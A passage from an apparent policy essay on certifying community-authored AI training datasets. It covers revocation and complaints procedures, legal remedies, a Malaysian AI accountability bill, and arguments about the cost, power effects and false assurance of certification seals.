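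China has gone furthest towards state certification of values. Its standard for generative AI sets thresholds for sampling training data, so an assessor draws items and counts the failures much as the cooperative's auditor would. However, the state decides what counts as a failure under the national standard, whereas the members decide in the cooperative's audit. A dataset could therefore pass the national test while misrepresenting the group's norms, or fail because it represented them accurately.

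### Complaints, correction and revocation

If nobody can withdraw a certificate, it soon becomes advertising. The three members who hear objections to the cooperative's examples can correct an answer, but they can't judge whether the auditor did the job properly, so complaints about the certificate have to go to someone else.

The remedy depends on what went wrong. If example 412 tells a bereaved family to send their guests home too early, the committee can rewrite it and retrain the assistant, and the auditor can recheck the affected examples. If the card gives a false turnout, the auditor should suspend the certificate while checking whether the motion passed. If the meeting never took place, the auditor should revoke the certificate from the date it was issued and say so publicly, so that both past and future users know not to rely on it.

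Revocation works only if people hear about it. A PDF of the certificate will keep circulating after the auditor withdraws it, so the auditor should keep a public page with the dataset's fingerprint and current status, and the certificate should be little more than a link to that page. A hosting platform could show the status beside the download button. This is probably the most useful thing a platform can do, since it requires no knowledge of anyone's norms.

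The complainant needs protection too. In a building of 600 people, a widow who disputes what the elders approved may be easy to identify even if nobody names her. She should be able to complain directly to the auditor, and the auditor should be able to act without revealing that a complaint prompted the check.

Compensation is a less reliable remedy. Under agency law, someone who claims authority they lack may have to compensate an outsider who reasonably relied on the claim. That might help a neighbouring cooperative that paid for the dataset and had to replace it. The sixty are in a weaker position because they did not rely on the claim and lost no money. Their harm was hearing a stranger's version of their custom presented as their own, and a court would struggle to put a monetary value on that.

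Malaysia may go further. According to Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026), the government was drafting a bill in June 2026 that would hold people or organisations accountable for harm from AI. Such a law would make it harder for a developer to blame the model. Its final text would determine whether a false claim of religious or communal authority counts as harm.

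### The case against certification

Certifying a dataset can easily cost more than training a model on it. For the cooperative, the auditor would trace the random sample, the 30 mourning examples and 47 of the unedited answers, a total of 136 checks taking about 23 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, the auditor would charge about $2,300, more than 45 times the cost of training the assistant. The endorsement test, with the unlabelled control answers mixed in, would take another 120 hours of members' time. Unlike a large company, a prison support group can't absorb that expense and time, so if users came to expect a certificate, the groups that most need their own models might be the first to give up.

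A second objection is that certification strengthens whoever already speaks for the group. An auditor looking for a mandate will go to the board, the bishop or the elders because they have official paperwork, which dissenters lack. Once the official dataset is certified, the dissenters' version looks inauthentic, even if more people agree with it. The objection is most serious where leaders can punish dissent. Testing minority opinion separately doesn't fully answer it, since someone still has to decide which minorities to test.

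The third is false assurance. People are likely to read a seal as a general endorsement, even if the small print limits what it covers. NurAI's users may already read the word "Shariah-aligned" this way without any certificate. A certificate for quoting fatwas correctly might lead them to trust NurAI's advice on a marriage.

Careful wording can reduce the last two problems. A certificate could read "On 10 March the general meeting voted 97 to 31 to appoint the people who wrote these examples" and avoid the phrase "our community's values". Dissenters would then be free to publish their own examples under their own name, with their own vote count. Readers would also learn how the writers were chosen and by what margin, which a seal would not show. Some readers will look only at the logo if there is one, which is a good reason to leave it out.

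Most small groups don't need to pay for full certification. If the cooperative uses the assistant only in its own building, it can publish a signed data card, let a panel chosen by the sixty check the mourning examples, and keep a working complaints procedure. These are self-declarations, but the people affected can inspect the evidence and object in person. If a neighbouring cooperative wants to reuse the examples, the two houses could audit each other, which takes time but involves no fees. Each would be a second party with an interest in the result, which is useful because a buyer has reason to look for faults.

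The group could also pay for a certificate of mandate alone. The auditor would read the notice and minutes, phone ten voters and compare the motion with the subjects in the file, which might take a day. This certificate would cover the one claim that existing schemes miss and that nobody can check by reading the examples. Full certification makes more sense when a dataset leaves the group that made it, or when a landlord, hospital or government wants to apply it to people who can't refuse. The body that wants to use the dataset should then pay, because the people subject to it didn't ask for it.
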